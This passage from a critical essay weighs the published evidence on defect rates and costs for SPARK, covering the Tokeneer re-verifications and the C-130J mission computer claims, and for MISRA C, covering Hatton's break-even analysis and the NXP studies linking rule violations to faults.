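Three of the five defects could make the station misbehave, a rate of 0.3 per KLOC. People found all five by reading the code or analysing it with tools, not through use. Thomas may well be right that Tokeneer is among the most analysed programs ever written. The other Praxis projects never had this scrutiny, so comparing Tokeneer's 0.3 or 0.5 with the 0.04 for the smart-card system would be unfair to Tokeneer, as much as the claim of zero defects flattered it.

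Yannick Moy and Angela Wallenburg made a more systematic search in 2010. According to Cristiá and Rossi (2020), in *An Automatically Verified Prototype of the Tokeneer ID Station Specification*, Moy and Wallenburg asked why formal verification had missed Tokeneer's known problems, and recommended adding static analysis and code review to it. Jones credits them with finding 20 new problems, half of which could lead to system failure. At most three of the 20 can be core defects in Barnes's sense, because two defects were known by May 2009 and Barnes's total for the core two years later was five. Most of the others were probably in the support software, which was not developed with the full method, or were too slight to count. If so, Moy and Wallenburg's result is some evidence in favour of the method, since the support software is only about a third of the core's size.

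### Proving the code again

Several groups have tested their own proof tools on Tokeneer. One tool, from Paul Jackson and Grant Passmore at Edinburgh, automatically proved more than 90 percent of the conditions that the SPARK tools had generated. Such work mostly measures the new tool. A condition it fails to prove may still be true, and its proofs don't show that Tokeneer meets requirements that nobody wrote down.

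The most thorough repetition was the conversion to SPARK 2014, a newer version of the language. Altran and AdaCore translated the contracts in 2013 and 2014, which left 234 checks unproved. Moy's *Tokeneer Fully Verified with SPARK 2014* (AdaCore, 2018) describes how further work cut this to 39, each with a written justification. Most of the 39 concern text that the program builds from other values. The tool cannot prove, for example, that the name of a card state is always a short string, so a person has to justify that check by hand.

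Few of the 234 were related to faults in the program. Many arose because definitions used in contracts were hidden from the tool inside other parts of the code. Others arose because a contract looked up the operation an administrator was performing even when there was none. Moy lists no new defect in the original code.

The conversion did replace some human judgement with proof. In 2003 the team justified by hand a rule linking the number of log entries to the number of log files in use, reasoning that every public routine that changes these numbers keeps the rule true. In the new version the rule is part of the data type, and the tool checks that it holds at the start and end of each such routine.

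Moy also planted four vulnerabilities in the code: an information leak, a back door, a buffer overflow and an implementation flaw. The tools detected all four, which is a good demonstration of what they can do, but AdaCore chose the flaws and sells the tools. Even if the four flaws had been picked at random, a tool that catches only half of such flaws would have a one in sixteen chance of catching all four.

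### Gaps in the specification and its assumptions

Jim Woodcock and Emine Aydal, working with Rod Chapman of Praxis, looked for problems that a correct proof would not reveal. They wrote a second model of the station in a modelling language called Alloy, working from the requirements and independently of the Z specification. For each of 12 operations, they took the conditions that should hold before it starts and broke them one at a time. Alloy's analyser turned each case into a test, which they ran on the released software. The LRI notice advertised 12 "interesting" scenarios, and Cristiá and Rossi report a final count of nine anomalous behaviours.

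In one scenario, an employee enters and the door closes behind her but stays unlocked for a set period. A colleague without access inserts his card, overlooks the silent error message, and walks in, because a failed attempt to enter does not relock the door. The security properties do not require the person who enters to be the person whose card the station accepted.

Another scenario involves the default configuration that SPRE had noticed. A security officer wants to shorten the time the door stays unlocked from 30 to 15 seconds, but the station can't read his disk and installs its default settings. The default is also 15 seconds, so when he checks the value he thinks the update worked, and he doesn't notice that closing time has moved from 17:00 to 18:00. Woodcock's group argued that this breaks the property that the configuration changes only when an administrator is logged on, because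 no administrator had approved the defaults. Cristiá and Rossi later proved that property as Praxis had formalised it. The argument and the proof can both be right, because the formalised property requires only that an administrator be logged on, and one was.

In the remaining published scenarios, a new threshold for the audit alarm takes effect only after a restart, and an old file left on the disk overrides the new one. Woodcock's group did not think that any of the scenarios made Tokeneer insecure. The accidents are unlikely, and three of the four require an administrator. The requirements also assume that everyone with access to the building has passed a security check and that nobody attacks the station. Under that assumption the overflow fault could happen only by accident, but a malicious security officer could use it to crash the station and leave the door open.

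Cristiá and Rossi re-examined the specification by translating it from Z into a language that supports both execution and automated proof. Their tool proved 523 statements in about 14 minutes, covering the rules that every operation must preserve and four of the five security properties that Praxis had formalised. Praxis had only checked such statements by hand. The tool couldn't handle the remaining property, which limits how late the door may open, because it lacked a method for ranges of whole numbers.

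Cristiá and Rossi also found two weaknesses in the argument for the most important property, which governs when the door may unlock. First, Praxis's formula compares the state of the system before and after a single step, but the intended property depends on the whole sequence of steps before unlocking, from inserting the card to checking the finger. Z cannot express this, as Praxis admitted in its documentation. Cristiá and Rossi got closer to the intended property by also proving that the station can reach the unlocking step only through certain sequences. Second, for many of these proofs they had to assume that the station was not waiting to start an administrator's operation, since otherwise a shutdown could break the sequence. They found no mention of this assumption in Praxis's documents and suggested that the team may have thought it too obvious to write down. They did not show that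 the code misbehaves.

A group led by Islam Abdelhalim modelled Tokeneer's behaviour in activity diagrams, and a model checker found several deadlocks, states in which every part waits for another. A deadlock in a diagram can come from the diagram rather than the program, so this is weaker evidence about the delivered program than a test that runs it.

### Matters of style

Most of Spinellis's other complaints concern how easy the code is to read and change. It spells out the names of 17 log files one by one, where a C or Java programmer would generate them in a couple of lines. If the location of the files changes, someone has to edit all 17 names. It gives the name "list" to what programmers call a ring buffer, and it puts spaces around brackets in three different ways. (The repetition also inflates the number of lines written per day.)

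These points don't belong in a defect count, because they don't affect what the program does. Some of the repetition may have a reason. Generating a file name means building text from a number, the kind of operation that still needed a human justification in 2018. A list of fixed names is clumsy, but a tool can check it easily. Spinellis's stronger objection was that someone has to compare each name with its number by eye, since the SPARK tools would not detect two names in the wrong order.

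### Which zero holds

The zero-defect figure is accurate as a test result. In a simulated year of expected use, SPRE recorded no failure within the project's scope caused by the core's code. That is a good result for a program of about 10,000 lines, but it is compatible with a fairly ordinary defect rate. SPRE also wrote the security requirements as well as the tests, so if it misunderstood what the station should do, its tests would have contained the same misunderstanding.

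The claim of zero defects is wrong as a statement about the code. The core contained at least three real faults at delivery, one of which could stop the program with the door open. The core was also not proved free of run-time errors in 2003, because the proofs left out overflow. The 2018 version has a much better claim to being proved free of them, subject to the 39 justifications and the usual assumptions about the compiler and the code outside SPARK. That claim covers one class of error in a revised program and was made 15 years later with better tools, so AdaCore was right to publish it without a defect density.

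## The C-130J: defect and cost claims from one aircraft

SPARK's best-known defect figure comes from Tokeneer, and its best-known cost figures come from the C-130J. Lockheed has built the C-130 Hercules, a military and civil transport aircraft, since 1955. For the J model it kept the airframe but replaced the engines, propellers and electronics. FlightGlobal's *Development problems overcome, the C-130J is being prepared for entry into service* describes how digital electronics, including a central mission computer, made the navigator unnecessary, so two pilots could fly the aircraft.

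The software had to meet DO-178B, the civil standard, which sets five levels according to the harm a failure could do. Level A covers software whose failure could prevent the aircraft from flying on and landing safely. Level A tests must achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For the decision "A and (B or C)", two tests are enough to produce both a true and a false result, but MC/DC takes at least four. Engineers may have to repeat much of this testing each time they fix an error.

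### The mission computer and the bought-in code

Two mission computers coordinate the aircraft's systems and pass data between devices such as the radar, engine controls, fuel system and cockpit displays. Backup programs run in two further units. Martin Croxford of Praxis and James Sutton of Lockheed described this software in *Breaking Through the V and V Bottleneck*, a mid-1990s paper that Praxis later reprinted in its sales brochure *SPARK*. The software came to about 200,000 lines and performed a great many functions, but they were independent of each other and easy to specify.

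Lockheed wrote the requirements as tables, a technique developed by the computer scientist David Parnas. Each row gives a range for every input and the formula for the output within those ranges. A reader can check that the rows cover every combination of inputs. Programmers filled in templates to produce the detailed design and the code, and editor scripts did much of the routine work.

The C-130J project began using SPARK partway through. The UK Ministry of Defence chose the aircraft during the software design and asked for extensive static analysis, so Lockheed approached several British firms, including the one that had developed SPARK. Chapman (2019) recalled in *Thorough Test Suite?*, a discussion on the system safety mailing list, that a Praxis team worked on the mission computer at Lockheed in late 1995. In his earlier paper on industrial uses of SPARK, he wrote that about 80 percent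 of the mission computer's core software was in SPARK.

Subcontractors supplied the software for other parts of the aircraft. They used their own methods and a variety of languages, so the quality of the code depended on many teams.

### Lockheed's claims

| Lockheed's claim | Compared with | Other versions |
|---|---|---|
| Code quality 10 times better | Industry norms for Level A software | Chapman: under a tenth of the expected fault density, in code reaching MC/DC testing |
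| Productivity 4 times higher | Earlier comparable programmes | Amey's summary gives no comparison |
| Development at half the cost | Typical code that is not safety-critical | Amey repeats it unchanged |
| Certification testing at under a fifth of the cost | Normal cost in industry | Chapman: 80 percent below the expected MC/DC budget |
| Productivity 4 times higher again on the C-27J, a smaller aircraft | The C-130J | Praxis Critical Systems: 16 times higher overall |

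Croxford and Sutton's paper contains none of these ratios. They wrote it while the work was under way, describing the proofs as straightforward "so far". They argued that tracing a bug from test results costs more than formal analysis of the same code, but gave no hours or sums of money. Sutton presented the claims about quality, productivity and development cost at a workshop at an Ada conference in 2000. Praxis then repeated them in its brochure and Amey in his article, but neither added the line counts, hours or defect counts needed to check them.

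The claim about testing is older than the workshop. In the sentence that both Amey and the brochure quote, the testing "is being successfully conducted" at under a fifth of the normal cost, so Lockheed had not finished it. Amey doesn't name the source of the sentence, but it may come from one of two papers he lists, from 1994 and 1995, by Sutton and Bernard Carré, who had helped create SPARK. If so, Lockheed made the claim before or while it was adopting SPARK, and the figure must have been partly a forecast.

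The baseline for the testing cost also changed as people repeated the claim. Lockheed compared its cost with the rest of the industry's, but Chapman compared it with Lockheed's own expected budget. Amey asks how SPARK helped Lockheed "reduce its formal FAA test costs by 80 percent" (the FAA is the American aviation regulator), which suggests that Lockheed had once paid five times as much. The three comparisons would give the same percentage only if Lockheed's budget and its previous cost had both equalled the industry's normal cost.

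Amey's summary omits the baseline for the quality claim. Amey writes that a large avionics project reported a "10-fold quality improvement by adopting such methods", which turns a comparison with an industry norm into a before-and-after effect. Chapman's version is narrower and more informative because he specifies that the count covers faults still in the code when it reached MC/DC testing. His claim therefore describes the code's quality before the most expensive tests and gives no figure for defects in service.

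### Do the claims fit together?

Suppose a line of ordinary, non-critical software costs 100 units. Amey repeats a common estimate that Level A software costs five times as much, or 500. Lockheed claims its code cost half as much as non-critical software, or 50, which is a tenfold saving on Level A. But if productivity was four times that of comparable earlier programmes, and cost follows productivity, those programmes cost only 200. Either Lockheed's earlier work was already much cheaper than typical Level A software, or the fivefold estimate is too high, or different things were counted for the two claims. Nobody outside Lockheed could tell which without the original figures.

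The saving on testing cannot by itself explain the fourfold gain in productivity. Lockheed reported that its programmers wrote SPARK at nearly the usual rate for Ada, so the gain had to come from elsewhere. If testing had taken 80 percent of the effort, the highest share that Amey mentions for all verification, cutting it to a fifth would have left 36 percent of the original total, a gain of 2.8 times. For a fourfold gain, testing would have had to take 94 percent of the effort. The remainder could easily have come from the templates, which make repetitive code quick to write and change.

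The C-27J claim is even weaker. Lockheed reused some of the C-130J's code and by then had years of practice with its process. If three quarters of the C-27J's lines had been reused at no cost, productivity per delivered line would have quadrupled without anybody working faster. Lockheed did not say what share it reused. Amey and Praxis both mention reuse and process maturity alongside the figure, but the Praxis brochure then multiplies the two fourfold gains to give "a 16 fold productivity improvement overall". SPARK was one contributor to the first gain, and the second comes from comparing two projects that both used SPARK.

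### One bug, three accounts

Praxis argued that because SPARK was introduced partway through the project, Lockheed could clearly identify its benefits. A record of testing effort before and after the change would have been valuable evidence. The only published detail is a bug, the faulty alert function that Amey used to illustrate SPARK.

Amey reports that a week of normal testing failed to diagnose the fault, which took 20 minutes to diagnose once the module was in SPARK. Chapman gives 30 person-days, "and some nights", against about one person-hour. Both accounts can be right, since six people working for five days make 30 person-days, and the hour may include analysing the rest of the package. The SPARK analysis was about 120 times faster in elapsed working time, and Chapman's figures imply a 240-fold saving in labour. SPARK was bound to do well on this kind of bug. Amey quotes Lockheed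 as saying that it obtained such efficiencies repeatedly, but published no other case.

Chapman wrote that "SPARK cannot take all the credit" for the saving on tests. He also credited Lockheed's mature processes, its formal requirements, and the ability to generate test cases directly from the specification. Croxford and Sutton's paper gave a similar list, with the architecture first, then formal specification and strict design rules, and finally the technology for proving SPARK code against its requirements.

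Praxis printed that last item in the brochure under the heading "Lockheed on SPARK", and Amey introduced it with "As Lockheed put it", but the sentence comes from the joint paper, whose first author worked for Praxis. The passage is also about proof, which contributed nothing to the saving on tests. Chapman explains that Lockheed used only SPARK's basic flow analysis before MC/DC testing, and that the proofs came later, in the UK. This makes the testing claim more useful to a project considering SPARK, because flow analysis takes much less effort than proof.

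### The comparison between languages

The other famous C-130J figures came from the Ministry of Defence's outside analysis. According to Praxis's brochure, the SPARK code had one tenth of the residual error rate of the Ada code, which had one tenth of the rate of the C code. If both ratios held, the C code's rate would be a hundred times that of the SPARK code. Amey repeated the ratios in 2002, but neither he nor the brochure cited a report for them.

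Rates for each language appeared in November 2003 in an article by Andy German in CrossTalk, the American defence software magazine that had published Amey. German worked for QinetiQ, where his group advised the Ministry on certifying large military aircraft. Amey (2004) recommended the article to an Ada newsgroup. German counted anomalies, meaning anything that the analysts recorded as wrong. His table gives these rates per thousand lines:

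| Language | Worst | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 500 | 26 to 167 | 12.5 (generated by a tool) |
| Pascal | 167 | 50 | 50 |
| PL/M | not given | 20 | not given |
| Ada | 50 | 25 | 4.8 (generated by a tool) |
| Lucol | not given | 12.5 | not given |
| SPARK | not given | 4 | not given |

The average for SPARK is about a sixth of the average for Ada, rather than a tenth. Ada's average is 15 to 96 percent of C's, depending on which end of C's range one uses. The ratio between the worst Ada program and the worst C program is one tenth. Praxis and Amey may have used different data, since they published before German's article, but the table does not support their two ratios. In his 2004 post, Amey kept "an order of magnitude" for Ada against C but described SPARK's error rate only as "significantly lower" than Ada's.

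It is also unclear what "average" means. For Pascal, the average equals the best result even though the worst is more than three times higher, which is impossible for an ordinary mean that includes the worst program. German may have given a typical value or left out the worst programs. The article also covers military aircraft in general and cites a 1999 Aerosystems report on the C-130J, so some rows may describe code from other aircraft. Jones (2019), in the same discussion as Chapman, dismissed the article with "This is not data, it is a summary of the data".

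German added that about 1 percent of the anomalies had safety implications. At 4 anomalies per thousand lines, 200,000 lines of mission computer code would contain 800 anomalies, 8 of them safety-related if the 1 percent applied there. But the 1 percent is an average across all the code, and the article does not break it down by language. If the share varied between languages, ranking them by safety-related anomalies could give a different order from ranking them by all anomalies.

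### Dewi Daniels's account

Dewi Daniels led one of the teams that did the analysis while working for Lloyd's Register, a British engineering and inspection company. He later spent six months at Lockheed writing part of the aircraft's safety case. In *Thorough Test Suite?*, Daniels (2019) told the mailing list that the analysis in German's article was flawed because time pressure had forced the teams to examine the code before anyone had tested it.

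Praxis and Amey had described the study quite differently. The Praxis brochure dates it after "the successful certification of the aircraft", and Amey says the code had "already been cleared" to Level A standards. Both credit the work to Aerosystems alone, whereas Daniels says that Lloyd's Register led it and analysed about half of the software.

The dates fit Daniels's account better. He dates the analysis to 1995 in one post and to about 1996 in another. Warwick, an aviation reporter, wrote that the months after the aircraft's roll-out in October 1995 were spent integrating hardware and software, and that certification flight tests began only after the first flight. FlightGlobal reported that those tests were due to finish at the end of October 1996. Granville and Harrison (1998) summarised the benefits of the assessment in *Use of Static Code Analysis to Support the Safety Certification*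 before the Ministry had taken delivery of the aircraft. Some of the work may have been done after the part Daniels saw, since the Aerosystems report that German cites dates from 1999.

The confusion may have come from the phrase "Level A code". A program's level depends on how dangerous its failure would be, so engineers assign it long before they finish testing. Daniels explained that the analysts looked only at Level A and Level B software because analysing everything would have cost too much. This software was due for the most rigorous verification but had not necessarily been through it yet.

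Daniels also disputed what the anomalies were. The analysts recorded anomalies in about seven categories, from faults that could cause a catastrophic failure to spelling mistakes in documents, often while the developers were still working. The SPARK figure of 4 per thousand lines is therefore not comparable with the 0.04 that Praxis published for MULTOS CA, which covers defects after delivery. A closer match is the roughly 12 per thousand lines that Praxis recorded during the development of SHOLIS, although the counting rules differed there too.

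He had personally analysed the worst C program, which had 500 anomalies per thousand lines. Its supplier had never written safety-critical software before and had given the job to a single contractor. The design did not match the requirements, and the code did not match the design. The engineer responsible for approving the program on the regulator's behalf rejected it, and Lockheed bought a replacement from another supplier. So the highest figure in the table describes a program that failed certification.

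Chapman asked whether Daniels meant that all of the code was untested or only the subsystems that Lloyd's Register had examined, and whether those were the systems behind German's comparison of Levels A and B. Daniels narrowed his claim, replying that some of the software might have been through the full DO-178B process but the majority had not. He said he had known about the work of the other Lloyd's teams and of Aerosystems, but his first-hand knowledge covers his own team's share.

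Daniels was writing from memory, 18 to 24 years after the event, and the wording of his claim has varied. In his 2014 message in *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats*, he wrote that the analysis preceded the end of testing "in many cases", a weaker claim than his first one in 2019. He is not neutral about SPARK, because he helped develop the SPARK Examiner before he joined Lloyd's Register and later worked for Praxis. But that history gives him no obvious reason to weaken a table that favours SPARK, which makes his objections more credible. German could have settled the matter, but Daniels says he tried to contact German and received no answer.

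### Did the extra testing achieve nothing?

German also used the same data to rebut the argument that extensive testing makes static analysis unnecessary. Level A requires MC/DC testing and Level B does not, yet static analysis found no significant difference between their anomaly rates. Praxis's brochure includes the same result, and Amey wrote that the finding raised questions about how well MC/DC works.

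The comparison is useful only if the code had already been through the testing. If most of the Level A programs had not yet had their MC/DC tests, they had not yet met the main requirement that set them apart from the other group, and similar anomaly rates would be expected. German also reported "surprising amounts of dead code", code that serves no purpose, in software developed to both levels. Coverage analysis under DO-178B exists partly to expose code that no test reaches, so large amounts of such code would suggest that developers had not finished that step. This supports Daniels only weakly, because code that runs but computes an unused result would pass a coverage check.

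Even with fully tested code, the total anomaly rate would be a poor measure of what MC/DC does, because it includes anomalies that testing can't remove, such as spelling mistakes in documents. If 1 percent of anomalies had safety implications and MC/DC removed all of them, the total rate would fall by only 1 percent, for example from 25 to 24.75 per thousand lines. A comparison between a handful of programs could not detect that difference.

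The conclusion still spread, and Martyn Thomas started the 2019 exchange by citing the analysis as evidence that MC/DC testing can leave very high defect densities. After Daniels's first message, Thomas (2019) replied that the article "certainly misled me" and asked whether the magazine should withdraw it and publish a correction. The admission was unusual, and Thomas had more reason than most to know the subject, since his company later owned SPARK.

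Daniels's account does less to weaken the finding that static analysis uncovered significant errors in Level A code, but that finding also changed slightly in the retelling. According to the brochure, the analysts found "safety-critical errors" in code after certification. Amey's article calls the errors "potentially safety-critical" and describes the code as "developed to" Level A. Amey's version could be accurate for code that had not yet been through its tests, but in that case the errors don't show what the tests would have missed.

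### The cost of proof

Praxis also reported that proving properties of the SPARK code was cheaper than the weaker analysis that the assessors applied to the other languages, but it published no costs. German's article reports that retrospective analysis cost an average of less than $13 million per aircraft, for about 500,000 lines of safety-critical code, or at most $26 a line. It also reports that proving code against a formal specification went at about five lines per person-day. At that rate, the 200,000 lines of the mission computer and its backups would take 40,000 person-days, or more than 180 years for one person. If the proofs on the SPARK code were cheaper than the weaker methods, they must have gone far faster than German's rate.

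This is quite plausible, because SPARK's designers built the language to make proof easier, and the mission computer's functions were simple. Nick Lusty's later experience supports it. In *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats*, he described going to Aerosystems around 2009 to repeat the proofs on a new release of the mission computer software. The new release was in Ada but no longer in a subset the SPARK tools could handle. He had to write SPARK code that stood in for the real routines, add contracts, and guide the proofs by hand where the automatic tool failed.

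Lusty found the work very labour-intensive and thought that writing the software in SPARK from scratch would have been quicker. He found no functional defects, which is a good sign for the release, but his proofs covered the stand-in code, so their value depended on how faithfully he had copied the original. Lusty did not explain why the maintainers had moved away from SPARK, which is surprising if keeping to it saved as much as Lockheed had claimed.

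### How much of the gap belongs to the language

German recommended SPARK as the most reliable approach to safety-critical software and wrote that it "consistently" achieved one anomaly per 250 lines. According to Daniels, there was only one SPARK program, so the results can't show consistency, and the "average" in the SPARK row is that program's own score.

A single program's defect rate is weak evidence about its language because rates vary so widely within each language. Ada programs ranged from 4.8 to 50 anomalies per thousand lines, and C programs differed by a factor of 40. Even if SPARK had no effect, the mission computer could have had the lowest rate of the Ada programs by chance. Among ten Ada programs of equal merit, for example, each would have a one in ten chance of having the lowest rate. German did not give the number of programs.

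Lockheed's own account contains other possible explanations for the low rate. Programmers filled in templates to write the mission computer's code, and the best results for C and for Ada both came from code that a tool had generated. The best Ada program had a rate of 4.8, close to SPARK's 4. Repetitive, highly regular code may get a low anomaly rate in any language. The mission computer's simple functions and tabular requirements would also have left less room for mistakes and for mismatches between the code and its documents.

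The developers of the SPARK program had also already run a static analysis tool on the code and corrected what it found, while many of the other suppliers were probably having their code analysed this way for the first time. So the comparison is partly between code before and after static analysis. The result still counts in SPARK's favour, since the language makes such analysis quick and thorough, but a team that ran a good analyser on its ordinary Ada might have closed some of the gap.

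The assessors' methods may also have differed by language. Daniels's team used MALPAS, a British toolset that translates a program into its own intermediate language before analysing it. That language has no pointers, so analysts had to remove them from C code, a large job that Ada rarely required. This closer manual work might have exposed more anomalies in C, or a poorer translation might have hidden some. German noted that people reading the code found about 60 percent of all anomalies, so the count depended heavily on the readers.

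Ellims (2019) asked whether the SPARK code was better because of SPARK or because better programmers wrote it. Lockheed's team had formal requirements, a mature process and help from the language's developers, while the worst C program came from a contractor working alone for a novice supplier. Separating the two explanations would require a comparison group of similar programs by similarly skilled teams, which the assessment didn't have.

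Daniels still thinks the data show an ordering. The SPARK program had a lower anomaly rate than the average Ada program, which had a lower rate than the average C program, and generated code did better than handwritten code. German's table shows the same ordering, though at the low end of C's range the gap between Ada and C is only 25 against 26. Two other results in the table don't fit a simple ranking by language quality. The average for PL/M, an older language for Intel processors, was lower than Ada's, and the best C program had half the anomaly rate of the average Ada program.

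## MISRA C: rule violations as a stand-in for defects

In the C-130J comparison, C programs had the widest range of anomaly rates of any language. The analysis probably predates MISRA's first rules, so those rates cannot show what a restricted subset of C achieves.

MISRA C has no equivalent of Tokeneer, a named program with a published size, cost and defect count. Praxis could promote SPARK with its own projects, but MISRA C belongs to a consortium, and the manufacturers who apply it probably gain little by telling competitors how many faults they found. They do have a reason to report compliance. According to exida, a firm that certifies safety-related products, the general industrial safety standard does not recommend plain C at its two strictest levels, but highly recommends C at all four levels if the project adds a language subset, a coding standard and static analysis. InformIT's *Coding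 Guidelines* says that interest in such rules comes from customers who want some assurance of quality from suppliers, and that many experienced developers see no positive value in the rules.

### What "compliant" means

MISRA C allows recorded deviations from some rules but not all. Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill (2021), in *A Rationale-Based Classification of MISRA C Guidelines*, explain that each of the 175 guidelines then in force was mandatory, required or advisory. Code must follow every mandatory guideline. Breaking a required guideline takes a formal deviation, while breaking an advisory one takes only a note in the project's records. Projects can also switch off advisory guidelines where checking has no value, for example in drivers supplied by a chip maker.

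A program can comply with MISRA C despite 2,000 properly justified deviations, but one unexplained breach of a required rule makes it non-compliant. The compliance label is useful to a buyer because it shows that somebody considered each breach, but it doesn't show the number of breaches or the defect density.

### From violations to savings

To argue that rule checking saves money, one has to assume that code with fewer violations has fewer faults, that fewer faults lead to fewer failures in use, and that avoiding those failures and repairs saves more than the checking and rewriting cost. Most sales material claims the saving without addressing these assumptions.

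A single count of violations mixes very different things. Hatton (2005), in *Language subsetting in an industrial context*, gives these two examples:

```c
float32 = 1.5;     /* 1.5 has type double, so C converts it */
a[i] = ++i;        /* i changes and is read in one expression */
```

The conversion in the first line is safe, but Hatton reports that the 2004 rules forbid it. The second line has undefined behaviour, so different compilers may store the value in different places. A tool that reports both lines has found two rule violations but only one fault.

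Even a real fault may never cause a failure. Violation counts also depend on the tool. An earlier comparison that Hatton cites found very significant differences between tools that checked the same 1998 rules, partly because the rules were ambiguous.

### Hatton's break-even point

Hatton, a British software researcher, checked seven commercial packages, about 135,000 lines in total, against both the 1998 and 2004 rules. The packages included an engine management system, a digital television controller and a racing car's control system. He could implement only about 80 percent of each rule set in his tool, so the violation rates he reported were underestimates.

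He estimated that the 1998 rules produced about 50 violations with no known link to failure for every one that marked a real fault. The 2004 rules produced 29 percent fewer of these unhelpful reports, which improved the ratio to about 35 to 1. The rules that produced the most unhelpful reports were much the same in both editions, such as those on type conversions and the rule that the body of every if or while must be in braces.

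Such a ratio would merely waste time if correcting code were harmless. But corrections can introduce new faults. Edward Adams of IBM had estimated in 1984 that about 15 percent of corrections do so. Suppose a thousand lines contain f real faults that the rules detect and g harmless violations, the programmers "correct" all of them, and each edit adds a fault with probability p. The number of faults changes from f to

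p × (f + g)

The clean-up therefore makes the code worse whenever

p > f / (f + g)

Fixing violations removes more faults than it adds only if the chance that an edit introduces a fault is smaller than the share of violations that are real faults. That share is 1 in 51, or about 2 percent, for the 1998 rules and 1 in 36, or 2.8 percent, for the 2004 rules. Adams's figure of 15 percent is far above both.

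Taking the 15 percent literally gives an implausible result. Hatton found about 8 real faults per thousand lines in typical commercial C. With 35 harmless violations for each of them, programmers would make 288 edits per thousand lines and introduce about 43 faults while fixing 8. Adams measured corrections to real faults, which require understanding what went wrong. Putting braces around a single statement takes much less thought, and a tool can often do it. The risk for this kind of edit is surely well below 15 percent, but Hatton's conclusion holds as long as it exceeds 2.8 percent, and a team changing thousands of type conversions by hand under time pressure could plausibly make mistakes that often.

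The ratio is also rough. Hatton took the figure of 8 from his earlier measurements, without recording faults in the seven packages, and assumed in MISRA's favour that the rules would detect all of those faults. He had also just published his own smaller subset of C, based only on rules with a measured link to failure, which made him something of a competitor to MISRA.

One of his results supports rule checking. Five of the seven packages violated the C standard in ways their compilers had not reported, at an overall rate of about 4 violations per thousand lines. The satellite communication system accounted for about 80 percent of these violations. Both editions of MISRA C require conformance to the C standard, so a project that enforced that rule would have found them.

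### Two television projects at NXP

Cathal Boogerd and Leon Moonen tested the link between violations and faults directly, using records from the chip maker NXP. The first study, *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards* (2008), examined a driver of about 91,000 lines of C for a small card that let phones receive television. The driver's developers had not followed any coding standard, so the violations were still there to study, and their records linked each reported problem to the lines changed to solve it.

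The researchers ran a commercial checker over 214 versions of the code and followed every violation from version to version. A violation counted as a hit if programmers later changed or deleted the line while fixing a fault, and as a miss if they changed it for another reason or never touched it. A line picked at random would be a hit about 17 percent of the time, because that share of all the lines in the project's history was involved in a fix.

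Boogerd and Moonen chose a larger and more mature NXP television component for their follow-up, *Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults* (2009).

| | Phone television driver | Television component |
|---|---|---|
| Period | August 2006 to June 2007 | June 2006 to April 2007 |
| Versions checked | 214 | About 40 |
| Rules with any violation (of 141) | 72 | 88 |
| Rules that predicted fixes better than chance | 9 | 10 |
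| Rules that never pointed to a fix | 29 | About half |

Taken together, the rules did worse than chance in the first project. Boogerd and Moonen sorted them into three groups, and in each group between 3 and 7 percent of violations were hits, compared with 17 percent of random lines. If a correction has a 15 percent chance of adding a fault, as Adams found, enforcing 61 of the 72 rules would have added more faults than it removed. Boogerd and Moonen concluded that following the whole standard might have made the software less reliable.

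Four of the nine successful rules had only two violations each, one a hit and one not. The researchers' test gives such a rule a score of 97 percent, the chance that two random lines include at most one hit (1 − 0.17²). But the chance that two random lines do at least as well as the rule, by including one or more hits, is 31 percent (1 − 0.83²), so those four results are no evidence for the rules. The strongest result was for rule 14.2, which forbids statements that have no effect. About 67 of its 258 violations were hits, compared with about 44 expected by chance.

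The same caution applies to the 29 rules whose violations never matched a fix, because 12 of them had five or fewer violations. Five randomly chosen lines would all miss a fix about 39 percent of the time. Only five of the 29 rules had enough violations that finding no matches would be unlikely by chance.

In the second project, only 17 percent of the files changed. At first, violations of 28 rules seemed to predict faults, but for 18 of those rules the result disappeared when the researchers compared violations only with other lines in the changed files. Violations of those 18 rules were mostly in files that people were working on.

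The two studies hardly agreed on which rules were useful. Boogerd and Moonen report one rule in common, 8.1, which requires functions to have proper declarations. Their tables show a second, 12.13, which discourages mixing the ++ operator with others in an expression, as in Hatton's second example. If each study had picked its rules at random from the 88, the expected overlap would be about one. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that any particular rule predicts faults in general, although it is at least obvious how violating 12.13 could cause them.

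Three of the ten rules in the second study concern arithmetic conversions, which an architect on the project had already linked to known faults. One of them, rule 10.1, was also the noisiest of the 2004 rules in Hatton's seven packages and did worse than chance in the first NXP project. A rule that isn't worth enforcing on one product can therefore be worth enforcing on another, even within one company. Boogerd and Moonen recommended starting with a few rules suited to the product and adding others once those had proved useful.

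Total counts are even less useful for comparing projects. Violations affected 30 percent of the lines in the television component, and a single rule caused 83 percent of the violations. Judging by the counts, it was the rule about comment style. A script that replaced one comment marker with another could have quickly cut the violations by four fifths without changing what the program did.

### Why falling curves mislead

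A joint fall in violations and faults over the life of a project is weak evidence for rule checking, as the first NXP study shows. While the team was adding features, no rule's violation density correlated with the density of open faults. In the later months, when the team was fixing faults, 40 rules showed a positive correlation. When the researchers checked whether violations were on the lines that the fixes had changed, only seven of those 40 rules did better than chance.

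The simpler cause of the correlation was that people tidy up and rewrite code near the end of a project while they close the remaining problem reports, so many quantities fall at the same time. But the total number of violations was rising, partly because somebody had added one very large header file, when the number of open faults fell sharply.

These studies also underestimate the rules. When a programmer fixes a fault by adding a forgotten check, the new lines match no earlier violation, so the fix isn't counted in the rule's favor. A violation that marks a fault nobody had found by the end of the project is counted as a false alarm. The studies test whether violations predict faults in code written without the rules, so they cannot measure the faults that programmers would have avoided if they had known the rules from the start. In the first project, 69 of the 141 rules had no violations,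 either because the programmers already avoided the construct or because it never came up, so the data cannot show whether those rules are valuable or useless.

### What the rules are for

Bagnara and colleagues, who defend MISRA C, argued in 2018 that it is a way of preventing errors and has little in common with looking for bugs. For example, one rule advises against converting an integer to a pointer. Embedded software sometimes has to do this because hardware registers sit at fixed addresses. The conversion is dangerous elsewhere, so programmers may use it only if it is necessary and safe and they can quickly convince a colleague of both. On this view, a report of such a conversion should prompt a review, and Hatton's "false positives" are correct reports of code that the programmer should be able to justify.

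They also argue that following a rule literally can defeat its purpose. For example, one rule forbids reading a variable before it has a value. A clever tool can trace the variable through nested loops and prove that the code is safe, but a reviewer may not be able to follow the proof. They consider the result bad, even when there is no fault, if a person needs more than about a minute per variable to confirm it. They would prefer a cruder check that rejects some safe programs but keeps the rest easy to read, much like SPARK's stricter initialization rule.

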